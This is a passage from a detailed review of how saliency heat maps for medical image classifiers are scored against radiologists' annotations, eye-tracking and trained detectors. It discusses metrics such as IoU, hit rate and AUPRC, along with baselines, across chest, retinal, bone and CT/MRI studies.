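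The hit rate is lenient when a finding appears in several places. Under the rule described in *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), a peak inside any one of the boxes counts as a hit, so a map that finds one nodule out of six gets full credit. The metric also depends on a single pixel, so a small change in a map with two nearly equal peaks can turn a hit into a miss. An energy-based version, which the 2024 review also describes, divides the total brightness inside the reference by the total brightness of the map. The map in the Otsu example would score 4/11.2, or 0.36.

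A map can also miss the expert's outline because it accurately shows the model relying on a shortcut, such as a chest tube when detecting pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues point out that much of the tube may lie outside the outline of the pneumothorax, and *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) suggests that such misses may be the most informative cases.

### Area under the precision-recall curve

Arun and colleagues avoided choosing a threshold. They treated each pixel's value as a prediction that the pixel is diseased, and calculated precision and recall at every possible threshold. The area under the resulting curve, the AUPRC, can be written as a sum over the thresholds from high to low:

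$$\mathrm{AUPRC} = \sum_k (r_k - r_{k-1})\,p_k,$$

where $p_k$ and $r_k$ are the precision and recall at threshold *k*, and $r_0 = 0$. Only the order of the pixels matters. The map in the Otsu example has an AUPRC of 1, because its four brightest pixels are the diseased ones, although the region that Otsu's method extracts from it has an IoU of 0.25. If the diseased pixels were instead the dimmest four in the square, precision would be 1/13 on reaching the first of them and 4/16 on reaching the last, and the AUPRC would be 0.17.

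Pixel-level AUROC would be a poor substitute for AUPRC. In a 100-pixel image with a 4-pixel finding, a uniformly bright 16-pixel square covering the finding has an AUROC of 0.94, because the 84 healthy pixels outside the square all rank below the diseased ones. Its AUPRC is 0.25, which better reflects that three quarters of the highlighted pixels are healthy. Arun and colleagues chose AUPRC because findings usually occupy a small part of a radiograph.

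The drawback is that the AUPRC of a random map depends on the size of the finding. If 4% of the pixels are diseased, then about 4% of the pixels that a random map ranks highest will be diseased too, wherever the threshold lies. Precision stays near 0.04 as recall rises from 0 to 1, so the area is about 0.04. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) gives the general baseline as the number of positive cases divided by the number of all cases. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on film editing, confirmed it by simulation: sets of 10,000 random scores with 20% positives averaged 0.20. (The rule is only approximate for small images. With exactly 100 pixels, four of them diseased, the expected value is 0.08, but at 320 by 320 pixels it is 0.040.)

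For a finding that covers 30% of the image, a random map has an AUPRC of about 0.30. A score of 0.25 is worse than chance for that finding, but about six times chance for one that covers 4% of a full-sized image. The lowest possible score also depends on the finding's size. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) showed that no ranking can reach part of the precision-recall plot, and that the size of this part depends only on the share of positives. On the 100-pixel image, a map that ranked every diseased pixel last would still score 0.03 for a four-pixel finding and 0.17 for a 30-pixel one.

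AUPRC values for small and large findings cannot be compared directly. For each of their two image sets, Arun and colleagues averaged the training and validation annotations into one map and scored it on every test image. The average pneumothorax outline scored 0.142 and the average pneumonia box scored 0.465, although neither map depended on the image being tested.

### What to compare a score with

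A map of random numbers shows how much the size of the finding contributes to a score. Its peak falls inside the four-pixel outline 4% of the time and inside the 16-pixel box 16% of the time. Unlike random numbers, though, even an untrained network produces maps that follow the edges of the ribs and lungs to some extent. Arun and colleagues therefore also scored maps from networks with random weights. If the trained network's maps score no higher than these, training has not improved localization.

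The average of all training annotations controls for where a finding usually is. It gives every patient the same heat map, brightest where radiologists most often marked the disease. A saliency map has to beat this average to provide information about the individual patient, and most of those that Arun and colleagues tested did not. Qiu's control accounts for both location and size. It keeps the dimensions of the box extracted from the saliency map and moves the box to a shifted position, a random position or the centre of the image, then uses whichever scores best for that finding. A fixed box always counted as correct for an enlarged heart, so that finding cannot be used to test how well a map localizes. Three radiologists each beat the control on between four and seven of the other findings.

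A network trained to localize disease shows how much of it a computer can find after learning from expert annotations. Arun and colleagues trained a U-Net, which labels individual pixels, on the pneumothorax outlines, and a RetinaNet, which draws boxes, on the pneumonia boxes. Both networks scored higher than the saliency maps. If they had also scored poorly, the images or annotations might have explained the maps' low scores. But the networks were trained on the locations of disease and classifiers are not, so the gap doesn't show that a saliency method misrepresents its classifier. The gap does matter to a hospital that wants locations and could pay for the annotations.

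The human benchmark accounts for ambiguity in the reference annotations. Saporta and colleagues asked three other radiologists to outline the same findings, following the same instructions, and to mark the most representative point of each. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which reused these data, describes the resulting scores as a performance ceiling set by the variability between readers. That is slightly too strong, because Grad-CAM overlapped the reference more than the other radiologists did on two of the ten findings. A map can be closer to one pair of radiologists' outlines than a third radiologist's outline is, particularly where the boundary is a matter of opinion.

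### Choices that change the result

The main comparison by Saporta and colleagues uses only true positives, images where the classifier correctly detected the finding. They had told the radiologists which findings were present, and did not want to penalize the maps for the classifier's mistakes. This isolates the quality of the maps, but the classifier's mistakes would also affect a hospital using it. Suppose ten patients have a nodule, the classifier detects six, and the maps for those six have an average IoU of 0.4. If the four missed nodules count as zero, the average is 0.24, and if two false alarms also count as zero, it is 0.20. When Saporta and colleagues included misses and false alarms, the number of findings on which Grad-CAM did significantly worse than the radiologists rose from five to seven.

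Scoring maps only on the annotated findings that the model flagged can raise or lower the hit rate. At Stanford, the hit rate for Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network rose from 0.541 on all annotated findings to 0.687 on flagged ones, while the rate for their vision transformer fell from 0.368 to 0.151.

Saporta and colleagues also used an ensemble. They saved 120 versions of each network during training, chose the ten best for each finding, and averaged their predictions and maps. The best single version had a lower IoU than the ensemble for all ten findings and a lower hit rate for six. Averaging may cancel some quirks of individual maps, so the ensemble's score probably overstates how well a single classifier's maps would do.

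An average score across findings can either pool all the annotated boxes or weight each finding equally. There are between 79 and 180 NIH boxes per finding, so pooling them gives atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) more than twice the weight of nodules. Averaging the findings' separate scores weights them equally, but each score is based on few cases. Qiu puts the standard deviation from sampling alone at 0.02 to 0.054 per finding, which is large enough to hide a modest difference between two methods.

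A saliency map can score higher by favouring the centre of the image, without using any information about the patient. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that always pointing at the centre of a photograph did surprisingly well in the pointing game. Radiographs are more uniform than photographs, so the problem may be worse. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, measured this central bias with eye-tracking data from five radiologists who read the same 91 chest radiographs. One radiologist's gaze map had an average correlation of 0.632 with the combined gaze of the other four. A plain silhouette of the lung area did just as well, at 0.637. To correct for this, they subtracted each map's correlation with the average gaze over all the radiographs,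 aligned to the patient's lungs. The radiologists' score fell to 0.028 and the silhouette's to −0.187, which separated the two but left little of the original agreement. Radiologists also look at healthy areas, so their gaze differs from an outline of disease, but a map that highlights the middle of the chest would also benefit from central bias when scored against outlines.

Disagreement between radiologists limits what any of these scores can mean. The benchmark radiologists' highest average IoU was 0.720, for an enlarged heart, although their hit rate was above 0.9 for four findings. They often agreed on a finding's location but not its boundary. Saporta and colleagues mention several possible reasons for the disagreement, including the lack of clinical context, the discretion involved in drawing a boundary, and differences in training between institutions and countries.

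A one-pixel disagreement about a finding's border lowers the intersection over union (IoU) more when the finding is small. If one radiologist draws a square 12 pixels wide and another draws one 10 pixels wide centered inside it, the IoU is 100/144, or 0.69. If the squares are 6 and 4 pixels wide, the IoU is 16/36, or 0.44. A saliency map with an IoU of 0.44 on a small nodule could therefore agree with a radiologist's annotation as well as a second radiologist would, but the same value would be poor for an enlarged heart.

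### A visual check on ten images

Some researchers ask radiologists for an opinion instead of, or as well as, calculating a score. Han, Holste and colleagues (2022) did both in *Radiomics-Guided Global-Local Transformer for Weakly Supervised Pathology Localization in Chest X-Rays*. Their model combines a vision transformer with radiomics, which are measurements of texture and shape calculated by fixed formulas. Its heat maps come from the transformer's attention weights. They picked ten NIH radiographs at random from those without boxes and asked two radiologists, with 3.5 and 5 years of experience, to draw a box on each within 90 seconds. They report very high consistency between the radiologists and strong agreement with the heat map on every image except one, which showed a mass.

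The check shows that the maps can look reasonable to a radiologist, but ten images are too few to establish how often they do. Even if nine of the ten were clear successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. The images also cover eight findings, so there is only about one per finding. Han and colleagues did not calculate an overlap for these images or set a standard for agreement in advance. The radiologists also did not judge a comparison map, such as the average annotation, which might have looked just as convincing.

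The same paper scored the model on the 880 NIH images with bounding boxes. Averaged over the eight findings, 59% of cases reached an IoU of 0.1, but only 9% reached 0.5, including 0% of nodule cases. These results are compatible with the radiologists' favourable opinion, because a bright patch that covers a finding and a good deal of healthy lung can look like strong agreement but still fall below 0.5, as the 16-pixel square does against the four-pixel outline.

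## Agreement with radiologists on chest radiographs

By 2022, two teams had scored heat maps against expert annotations on hundreds of chest radiographs. Arun and colleagues tested whether a map locates disease better than guessing the same region for every patient, while Saporta and colleagues tested whether it locates disease as well as another radiologist. Neither team made the other's comparison, so a map could do well in one experiment and badly in the other.

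### Heat maps against an average annotation

Arun and colleagues trained binary classifiers, each for a single finding. For pneumothorax, they used 10,675 radiographs from the SIIM-ACR set and kept 1,068 for testing, 246 of which showed a pneumothorax. For pneumonia, they used 14,863 radiographs from the RSNA set and kept 1,486 for testing, 601 of which were positive. They started with InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 networks already trained to classify everyday photographs, then continued the training on radiographs.

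The team drew maps with eight methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, smoothed Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among these methods, as well as scores for the average annotation and for a network trained on the annotations (a U-Net for pneumothorax, a RetinaNet for pneumonia). Each score is a mean AUPRC followed by the standard deviation across images.

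| Source of the map | Pneumothorax outlines | Pneumonia boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients (lowest) | 0.024 ± 0.021 | 0.160 ± 0.128 |
| Average annotation | 0.142 ± 0.149 | 0.465 ± 0.268 |
| XRAI (highest) | 0.224 ± 0.240 | 0.519 ± 0.220 |
| Network trained on annotations | 0.404 ± 0.195 | 0.596 ± 0.260 |

XRAI was the only method that beat the average annotation, a single map of where each finding usually occurs, and it did so for both pneumothorax and pneumonia. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average, and the other four methods did significantly worse. On pneumonia, the other seven methods all scored below the average.

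Scores are much higher for pneumonia than for pneumothorax, but so is the score of the average annotation, because pneumonia boxes are larger and more predictable in position. One way to compare the two findings is to divide XRAI's improvement over the average annotation by the trained network's improvement over it. The result is 31% for pneumothorax (0.082 of 0.262) and 41% for pneumonia (0.054 of 0.131). XRAI therefore extracts some information about the individual patient, but less than half of what a network trained on annotations can find in the same images.

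Scores also vary widely around these averages. XRAI's standard deviation on pneumothorax is larger than its mean, and since an AUPRC cannot fall below zero, a minority of high scores must be raising the mean. A clinician looking at a single map would not know whether it was one of the high-scoring ones.

Arun and colleagues also compared these maps with the ones from networks with random weights. On pneumothorax, training improved the localization of six methods but made no significant difference to SmoothGrad or smoothed Integrated Gradients. On pneumonia it improved only plain gradients, Grad-CAM, XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did about as well with random weights, and the two smoothed methods did better with them. Whatever location information those four methods gave for pneumonia could have come from the appearance of the radiograph and the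 structure of the network. (XRAI passes this comparison but does poorly on a different test of whether its maps depend on training.)

The paper recommends using a detection or segmentation network to locate disease. Training one requires the annotation that heat maps were meant to avoid. The U-Net's training set had 1,931 radiographs with an outlined pneumothorax, and the RetinaNet's had 4,870 with boxes around pneumonia. Finding out that a heat map localizes badly takes far fewer annotated radiographs, so a hospital could check a map even if it could not annotate enough images to train a replacement.

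### Grad-CAM against other radiologists

Saporta and colleagues held heat maps to a higher standard than the average annotation by comparing them with the markings of other radiologists, and they covered ten findings instead of one at a time. Their article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 10 October 2022, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. The figures below come from the July 2022 preprint, and some differ in the published article.

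The team trained the classifiers on CheXpert images to recognize all the findings at once. They left out fractures and miscellaneous pleural findings because the test set had fewer than ten examples of each. They also left out pneumonia, which they regard as a clinical diagnosis that a radiologist cannot make from the image alone. They tested Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and five methods not in Arun's study: Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM that combine the feature maps differently. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the class score back through the network one layer at a time, using different rules from ordinary backpropagation. For occlusion, the team moved a 40-pixel-wide patch in steps of 40 pixels, so a 320-pixel image yields a grid of only 8 by 8 values.

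They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three network designs, and the other four methods on DenseNet-121 alone. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally localized best, so they used that pair for the detailed comparison with radiologists. They seem to have chosen it by its scores on the test images, which would slightly inflate its results. Arun and colleagues got better pneumothorax maps from InceptionV3 than from DenseNet-121, so the network design that gives better maps may differ between experiments.

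The preprint gives the size of each ensemble as 30 networks in its results section but as the best ten saved versions per finding in its methods section. It is also inconsistent about the human benchmark, with one caption mentioning two radiologists and the rest of the text three. According to the methods section, the three radiologists held Vietnamese certification and had 9, 10 and 18 years of experience.

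The preprint reports most results as the percentage by which Grad-CAM fell short of these radiologists. For example, if the hit rate were 0.9 for the radiologists and 0.6 for Grad-CAM, the gap would be 33%. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Intersection over union | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 26.6% worse (18.1 to 35.0) | 29.4% worse (15.0 to 43.2) |
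| Lung lesion, the largest gap | 76.2% worse (59.1 to 87.5) | 65.9% worse (35.3 to 91.7) |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM did significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM did significantly better | 2 | 0 |

Clinicians might most want help locating lung lesions, which include nodules and masses, because a small nodule is easy to overlook. The size of the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists on these lesions is uncertain, though. Chapagai and colleagues, who later used the frontal images from the same validation and test sets, counted only 10 radiographs with a lung lesion. Even at the end of the intervals most favourable to Grad-CAM, its overlap was 59% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate 35% worse.

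Grad-CAM had the better overlap on two findings, atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Its lead on consolidation was 56.1%. Grad-CAM may not have been better at finding the disease, since it had no significant lead in hit rate on either finding. Both findings can have vague edges, and a broad patch can score well when radiologists disagree about how far a finding extends. If the reference outline covers 100 pixels and a second radiologist outlines only the densest 40 of them, the second radiologist's IoU is 0.40. A heat map that covers all 100 pixels plus 80 pixels of healthy lung has an IoU of 100/180, or 0.56.

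Classification and localization performance differed most for support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and tubes. The classifier's AUROC for them was 0.969, among the highest of the ten. The maps had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357, among the lowest, while the radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9.

Why the devices scored so badly is harder to establish. A catheter a few millimetres wide crosses squares that are about 4 cm across on Grad-CAM's grid, so the brightest point could easily land beside it. The classifier may also have used something outside the reference outlines, such as an ECG wire. Saporta and colleagues set out the general problem with a thought experiment. Imagine two classifiers with perfect AUROCs, one that uses the disease and one that uses a confounder, and two saliency methods, one faithful and one not. Of the four combinations, three can be expected to produce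 badly placed maps:

| | Faithful method | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the disease | Well-placed map | Badly placed map |
| Classifier uses a confounder | Badly placed map | Badly placed map |

The badly placed map at lower left is useful because it reveals a confounder to the developer. The one at upper right could lead a hospital to reject a sound classifier. Both get a low score, so the team declined to say whether the networks or the saliency methods were at fault. The cause of a low score does not matter to a radiologist who only wants to know where the device is. The team did conclude that nobody should use a saliency map to judge whether a classifier relies on the right part of the image.

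### Size, shape and confidence

A radiologist who looked through the maps with Saporta and colleagues noticed that they were usually too large and ignored anatomical boundaries. Where a patient had several separate patches of disease, the map often merged them into one. To test these impressions, the team measured four features of each finding on the images where the classifier had detected it:

- size, as a share of the radiograph;
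- elongation, the long side of the smallest rectangle around the finding divided by the short side;
- irrectangularity, the share of that rectangle that the finding leaves empty;
- the number of separate instances.

A rim of air 12 cm long and 1 cm wide has an elongation of 12. A crescent that fills 40% of the rectangle enclosing it has an irrectangularity of 0.6.

They then fitted a straight line relating each feature to Grad-CAM's IoU. Each coefficient is the change in IoU as that feature goes from its lowest value to its highest.

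| Feature | Change in IoU | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Size | +0.566 | 0.526 to 0.606 |
| Elongation | −0.425 | −0.497 to −0.354 |
| Irrectangularity | −0.256 | −0.292 to −0.219 |
| Number of instances | −0.115 | −0.220 to −0.009 |

(The preprint gives two accounts of how the team scaled the features. In the other one, the units are standard deviations, but then no coefficient could be larger than the standard deviation of the IoU itself, which is at most 0.5 for a score between 0 and 1.)

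Some of the size effect comes from the measure itself, since the same error at the border lowers the score more for a small finding. But this is also true of the radiologists' markings, and the gap between them and Grad-CAM was still wider for findings that were small, elongated or irregular. Saporta and colleagues favour the coarse grid as the explanation. Each regression used a single feature, and many thin findings are also small, so the regressions can't separate the effects of the features. They also pooled all ten findings, so part of the size effect may reflect other differences between hearts and nodules.

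The evidence about multiple instances is weaker. The effect on IoU was not significant after the team corrected for the number of tests, and Grad-CAM's hit rate did not change significantly either. Only the gap in hit rate between Grad-CAM and the radiologists grew, by 0.470 (interval 0.114 to 0.825). If Grad-CAM's hit rate hardly changed, much of that growth probably came from the radiologists, who had more targets and needed to hit only one. The preprint's abstract lists multiple instances among the conditions with the largest gaps, but the published article's abstract does not.

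The team also found better overlap where the classifier was more confident. Across all ten findings and 2,365 cases, the rank correlation between the classifier's probability and the IoU was 0.285, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. The correlation was 0.690 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and highest for pneumothorax, at 0.734, though that value came from only 11 cases. Saporta and colleagues suggest that the maps may be safer to use when the classifier makes a positive prediction with high confidence.

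That suggestion needs some caution because this analysis included the classifier's mistakes. A false alarm has no reference annotation to overlap, so its IoU is zero if the map highlights anything. In their analysis of the full test set, the team also blanked the map whenever the probability was below a chosen level, which makes the IoU of a missed finding zero too. If the classifier is right more often when its confidence is high, confidence would correlate with IoU even if it were unrelated to how well the maps of correct predictions were placed. The pooled correlation is also too weak to be much use for a single patient.

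### Heat maps and radiologists' gaze

Outlines show where a radiologist decided the disease was, while eye-tracking shows where the radiologist looked while deciding. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared heat maps with their five radiologists' gaze on the 91 radiographs. They turned each reading into its own heat map by placing a blurred spot wherever the eyes rested, brighter the longer they rested there.

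The team trained two classifiers on 14 labels from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. One was a plain convolutional network with an average AUROC of 0.774. The other, at 0.769, had attention gates, small added modules that learn to strengthen some positions in the feature maps and suppress others. Because a radiologist's gaze is not tied to a single finding, the team merged the Grad-CAM maps for all 14 labels into one. The merged map matched the gaze better when every label had equal weight than when it included only the labels the classifier considered present. The team's explanation is that radiologists also have to look for diseases that turn out to be absent.

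Most of the agreement came from central bias, as it did for the radiologists' own scores. The team reported the first and last columns of the table. The difference between them is the correlation with the average gaze, which the correction removes.

| Map | Correlation with the other radiologists' gaze | Correlation with the average gaze | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.028 |
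| Silhouette of the lung area | 0.637 | 0.824 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, plain network | 0.437 | 0.504 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, network with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.314 | 0.029 |

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude from the last column that, once central bias is removed, a heat map can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is. However, the gated network's map has a much lower correlation with the actual gaze than another radiologist's does (0.343 against 0.632). Its score in the last column matches the radiologists' only because it also has a lower correlation with the average. The radiologists' score is just 0.028, and a map of random numbers would get about 0, so matching it takes little agreement. The gated map was also the best of eight that the team compared on the same 91 images.

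A second measure with the same correction gave a different result. It estimates how often a map is brighter at a point where a radiologist looked than at a point drawn from the average gaze, so 0.5 is chance. Other radiologists scored 0.558 and the gated network's map scored 0.529, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

Some evidence suggests that the remaining agreement is related to disease. On the 74 radiographs that most of the radiologists considered abnormal, the gated map's corrected correlation was 0.045 (interval 0.016 to 0.074). On the 17 normal ones, it was −0.047. The radiologists' scores followed the same pattern, at 0.048 and −0.056. Both the radiologists' gaze and the heat map seem to concentrate on abnormalities, but the effect is small. Because the team merged the maps of all 14 labels, these results also do not show that the map for a given finding is bright where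 a radiologist would look for that finding.

### Hit rates at three sites in 2026

In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues returned to the human benchmark with a harder test that included images from hospitals outside the training data. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on NIH radiographs, then scored Grad-CAM on held-out NIH images, the Stanford images annotated by Saporta and colleagues, and the VinDr-CXR test images from Hanoi. On the NIH test images, the two networks classified about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.837 over 14 findings.

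The main scores include every annotated finding, whether or not the network flagged it. For 520 of the Stanford findings, the points marked by Saporta's benchmark radiologists were also available.

| Annotated findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, with human benchmark (520) | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| Stanford, all (827) | 0.541 | 0.368 | not available |
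| NIH (191) | 0.487 | 0.188 | not available |
| VinDr-CXR (1,243) | 0.327 | 0.224 | not available |

The radiologists' interval, 0.862 to 0.915, is far above those of both networks. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 35% lower than theirs, not far from the average gap of 29.4% in the earlier preprint. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one averages the findings separately, uses an ensemble trained on Stanford images and includes only findings that the classifier detected. These differences could be expected to favour the earlier maps or at least change the figure, so the results are not evidence that Grad-CAM on this kind of network has become better or worse at locating disease since 2022.

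The transformer did much worse, and on the NIH images the peak of its map never fell on an annotated infiltration or pneumothorax. Since it ranked patients almost as well as the convolutional network, it must have used some informative part of these images. Either that part lay outside the annotated boxes or the map misrepresented it. Chapagai and colleagues already distrusted Grad-CAM on this transformer because it agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP, but they did not report hit rates for those two methods. The low scores are evidence against using this version of Grad-CAM to locate disease, but they reveal little about which parts of the images the transformer used.

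DenseNet-121's hit rate was lower in Hanoi, but its average AUROC over the ten findings that Chapagai and colleagues could compare rose from 0.829 on the NIH data to 0.893 on VinDr-CXR. They think the AUROC rose because VinDr-CXR has cleaner labels, which several radiologists agreed on, whereas a program extracted the NIH labels from reports. A hospital that checked only the AUROC after installing this classifier would not notice that its saliency maps now missed two out of three findings.

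The mix of findings is a more likely cause of the fall in hit rate from Stanford to Hanoi than the type of annotation. The Hanoi set, VinDr-CXR, includes many cases of pleural thickening, a narrow band at the edge of the lung, for which DenseNet-121's hit rate was 0.053. The Stanford annotations don't cover that finding. The type of annotation is unlikely to explain the fall because VinDr-CXR has boxes, which are easier to hit than Stanford's outlines. Moving to a new hospital didn't always lower the hit rate either, since DenseNet-121 scored higher at Stanford than on images from the hospital that supplied its training data.

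At the other extreme, DenseNet-121's hit rate for an enlarged heart was 0.964 on the NIH images. This is weak evidence of agreement with radiologists because the heart is large and always in nearly the same place. In Qiu's tests, a fixed box that ignored the saliency map's position always counted as correct for this finding. Neither Chapagai and colleagues nor Saporta and colleagues scored an average annotation or a fixed point for comparison. Some of the 0.575 at Stanford, where enlarged hearts are among the most common findings, must therefore reflect ordinary chest anatomy, but the amount is unknown without such a control.

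## Results in other kinds of medical image

Heat maps get less help from ordinary anatomy in other kinds of medical image than on chest radiographs. A sign of eye disease may be a few pixels wide, a CT scan may have hundreds of slices, and the traces that drowning leaves in the lungs have no clear edge. Studies of heat maps on these images used different measures, so scores can't be compared between studies. Comparisons within a study are more informative, because the measure stays the same while the target, the network or the method changes.

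### Small lesions in the retina

Diabetic retinopathy, a common complication of diabetes, leaves small lesions scattered over the retina, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages, and pale patches called hard and soft exudates. In *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020) scored heat maps on 81 retinal photographs from Indian patients. Two retinal specialists had outlined these four types of lesion on the photographs. The team trained three networks to grade the disease on 68,074 other photographs and applied ten saliency methods to each network. The main results come from 54 of the 81 images, and the team used the other 27 as a check.

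The team scored regions instead of pixels. They laid a 10 by 10 grid over each photograph and counted the lesion pixels in each cell. A microaneurysm pixel counted 47 times as much as a haemorrhage pixel, because microaneurysms make up only 1% of the lesion area but are crucial for early diagnosis. Let *D* be the 15 cells with the most lesion, *H* the 15 brightest cells of the heat map, and *n* the number of cells that contain any lesion. The score is

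$$\frac{|D\cap H|}{\min(15,\,n)}.$$

The 30 combinations scored between 0.21 and 0.51. Grad-CAM on the VGG16 network scored highest, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.55, so it found about half of the most important cells. On its two best images, it found 11 of the 15.

Every combination significantly beat a map of random values, which should score about 0.15 because it picks 15 cells out of 100. This control is lenient because the retina is round, and a circle that just fits the grid covers only about 79 of its cells. A map that picked 15 of those at random would score 0.19 without any information about the disease. The best combination clearly improved on that, but the weakest ones may have added very little.

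Some of Grad-CAM's lead may come from tuning. The team tried it on every layer of each network and kept the layer that scored best on the 54 images, an advantage most other methods did not have. The choice held up on the remaining 27 images, where the score was 0.48. With most methods, saliency maps from VGG16 scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher than those from the other two networks, although VGG16 was no better at grading the disease.

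When the team scored each type of lesion separately, the best combination reached 0.42 for microaneurysms but only 0.29 for soft exudates. The smallest lesions therefore scored highest, whereas on chest radiographs Grad-CAM's overlap fell sharply as findings got smaller. The measure probably explains part of this difference. A broad patch over a tiny dot has a very low IoU, but on the grid it counts as a correct cell. The networks also output a single severity grade, not a score for each type of lesion, so the team scored all four types using the same 15 brightest cells.

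A map could also score lower for highlighting real disease. The specialists did not outline some rarer signs of diabetic retinopathy, such as abnormal new blood vessels, and the networks may have used these signs. The study had no second, independent set of outlines, so it has no human benchmark for its figure of 0.51.

Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, summarize two other tests on eye disease. Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, checked maps from three network designs against clinicians, using retinal photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina (optical coherence tomography). Both the network and the saliency method significantly affected map quality. Singh and colleagues had 14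 clinicians judge 13 methods on three retinal diseases, and the results suggested that the best method for one diagnostic problem may not be the best for another.

### Bone radiographs

Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2022 conference abstract, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*. They trained InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 to separate normal from abnormal images in MURA, a Stanford collection of 40,561 radiographs of the arm and hand, and held out 1,276 images for testing. Three musculoskeletal radiologists drew boxes on the 638 abnormal test images, and a majority vote decided which pixels counted as abnormal, which makes this reference more reliable than the single-reader NIH boxes.

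Pixel-level AUROC for six methods ranged from 0.755 (Grad-CAM) to 0.863 (XRAI). The abstract describes this as reasonable localization.

Pixel-level AUROC can be high even when a map is much larger than the abnormality, so these numbers are less impressive than they look. If a fracture covers 4% of a radiograph, a uniform patch that covers it and 27% of the healthy pixels still scores 0.863, with an IoU of only 0.13. If the arm or hand fills 40% of the image, a plain silhouette of it scores 0.81, which is higher than Grad-CAM's score. The abstract gives no score for a silhouette or an average annotation, so the result doesn't establish that the maps located the abnormality within the limb.

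The abnormalities ranged from fractures to orthopaedic hardware, such as metal frames that hold broken bones in place. Hardware is large and bright while a fracture line is thin, so a pooled score doesn't show whether the maps did equally well on both. XRAI also ranked first in the chest experiments of Arun and colleagues, which is some evidence that its advantage comes from the method rather than the kind of image.

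Venkatesh's team also tested whether the maps depended on training and whether they stayed similar across retrained networks and different architectures. They conclude that no method met all their criteria, but in the abstract they list Integrated Gradients as passing each of these tests and describe its localization as reasonable.

### Scans made of many slices

In a CT or MRI scan, a map has to pick out the right slice as well as the right place within it. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, compared two ways of doing this. One was Grad-CAM on a 3D ResNet, a convolutional network that processes the whole volume at once. The other used the attention weights of their own model, the Medical Slice Transformer. That model passes each slice through an image encoder called DINOv2, then combines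 the slices in a small transformer. If $a_s$ is the attention that the transformer gives to slice *s*, and $b_{s,p}$ is the attention that the encoder gives to patch *p* within it, the map is

$$M(s,p) = a_s\,b_{s,p}.$$

A patch is bright only if both numbers are high, which keeps the map off slices that the transformer largely ignored.

A radiologist with five years of experience rated 50 randomly chosen maps per model from each of three datasets, without knowing which model had produced them. The radiologist judged whether each map highlighted a slice with the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core.

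| Scan | Map | Classifier's AUROC | Right slice | Lesion core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI (cancer) | 3D ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Breast MRI (cancer) | Slice transformer, attention | 0.94 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT (nodules) | 3D ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.92 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Chest CT (nodules) | Slice transformer, attention | 0.95 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
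| Knee MRI (torn meniscus) | 3D ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Knee MRI (torn meniscus) | Slice transformer, attention | 0.85 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

In total, the ResNet's maps marked the right slice 37 times out of 150 and never marked the core, while the transformer's maps marked the right slice 136 times and the core 57 times. The transformer's result is among the clearest favourable ones for any heat map, but the two networks used different saliency methods, so the gap does not show that attention is better than Grad-CAM. In a breast MRI example in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a map built from attention weights was as scattered as Grad-CAM's.

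A weak classifier could explain the ResNet's failure on knees, where its AUROC was 0.69, but not the chest CT result, where the two classifiers' AUROCs did not differ significantly. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between classification and localisation for pituitary tumours, with accuracy above 94% and a Grad-CAM hit rate below 13%. The ResNet's coarse grid is a more likely cause. Each volume had 32 slices, and the network contains a pooling step and four down-sampling blocks. Only two layers remain if four of these five steps halve the number of slices, and one if all five do. Grad-CAM could hardly highlight one slice more than its neighbours on such a grid.

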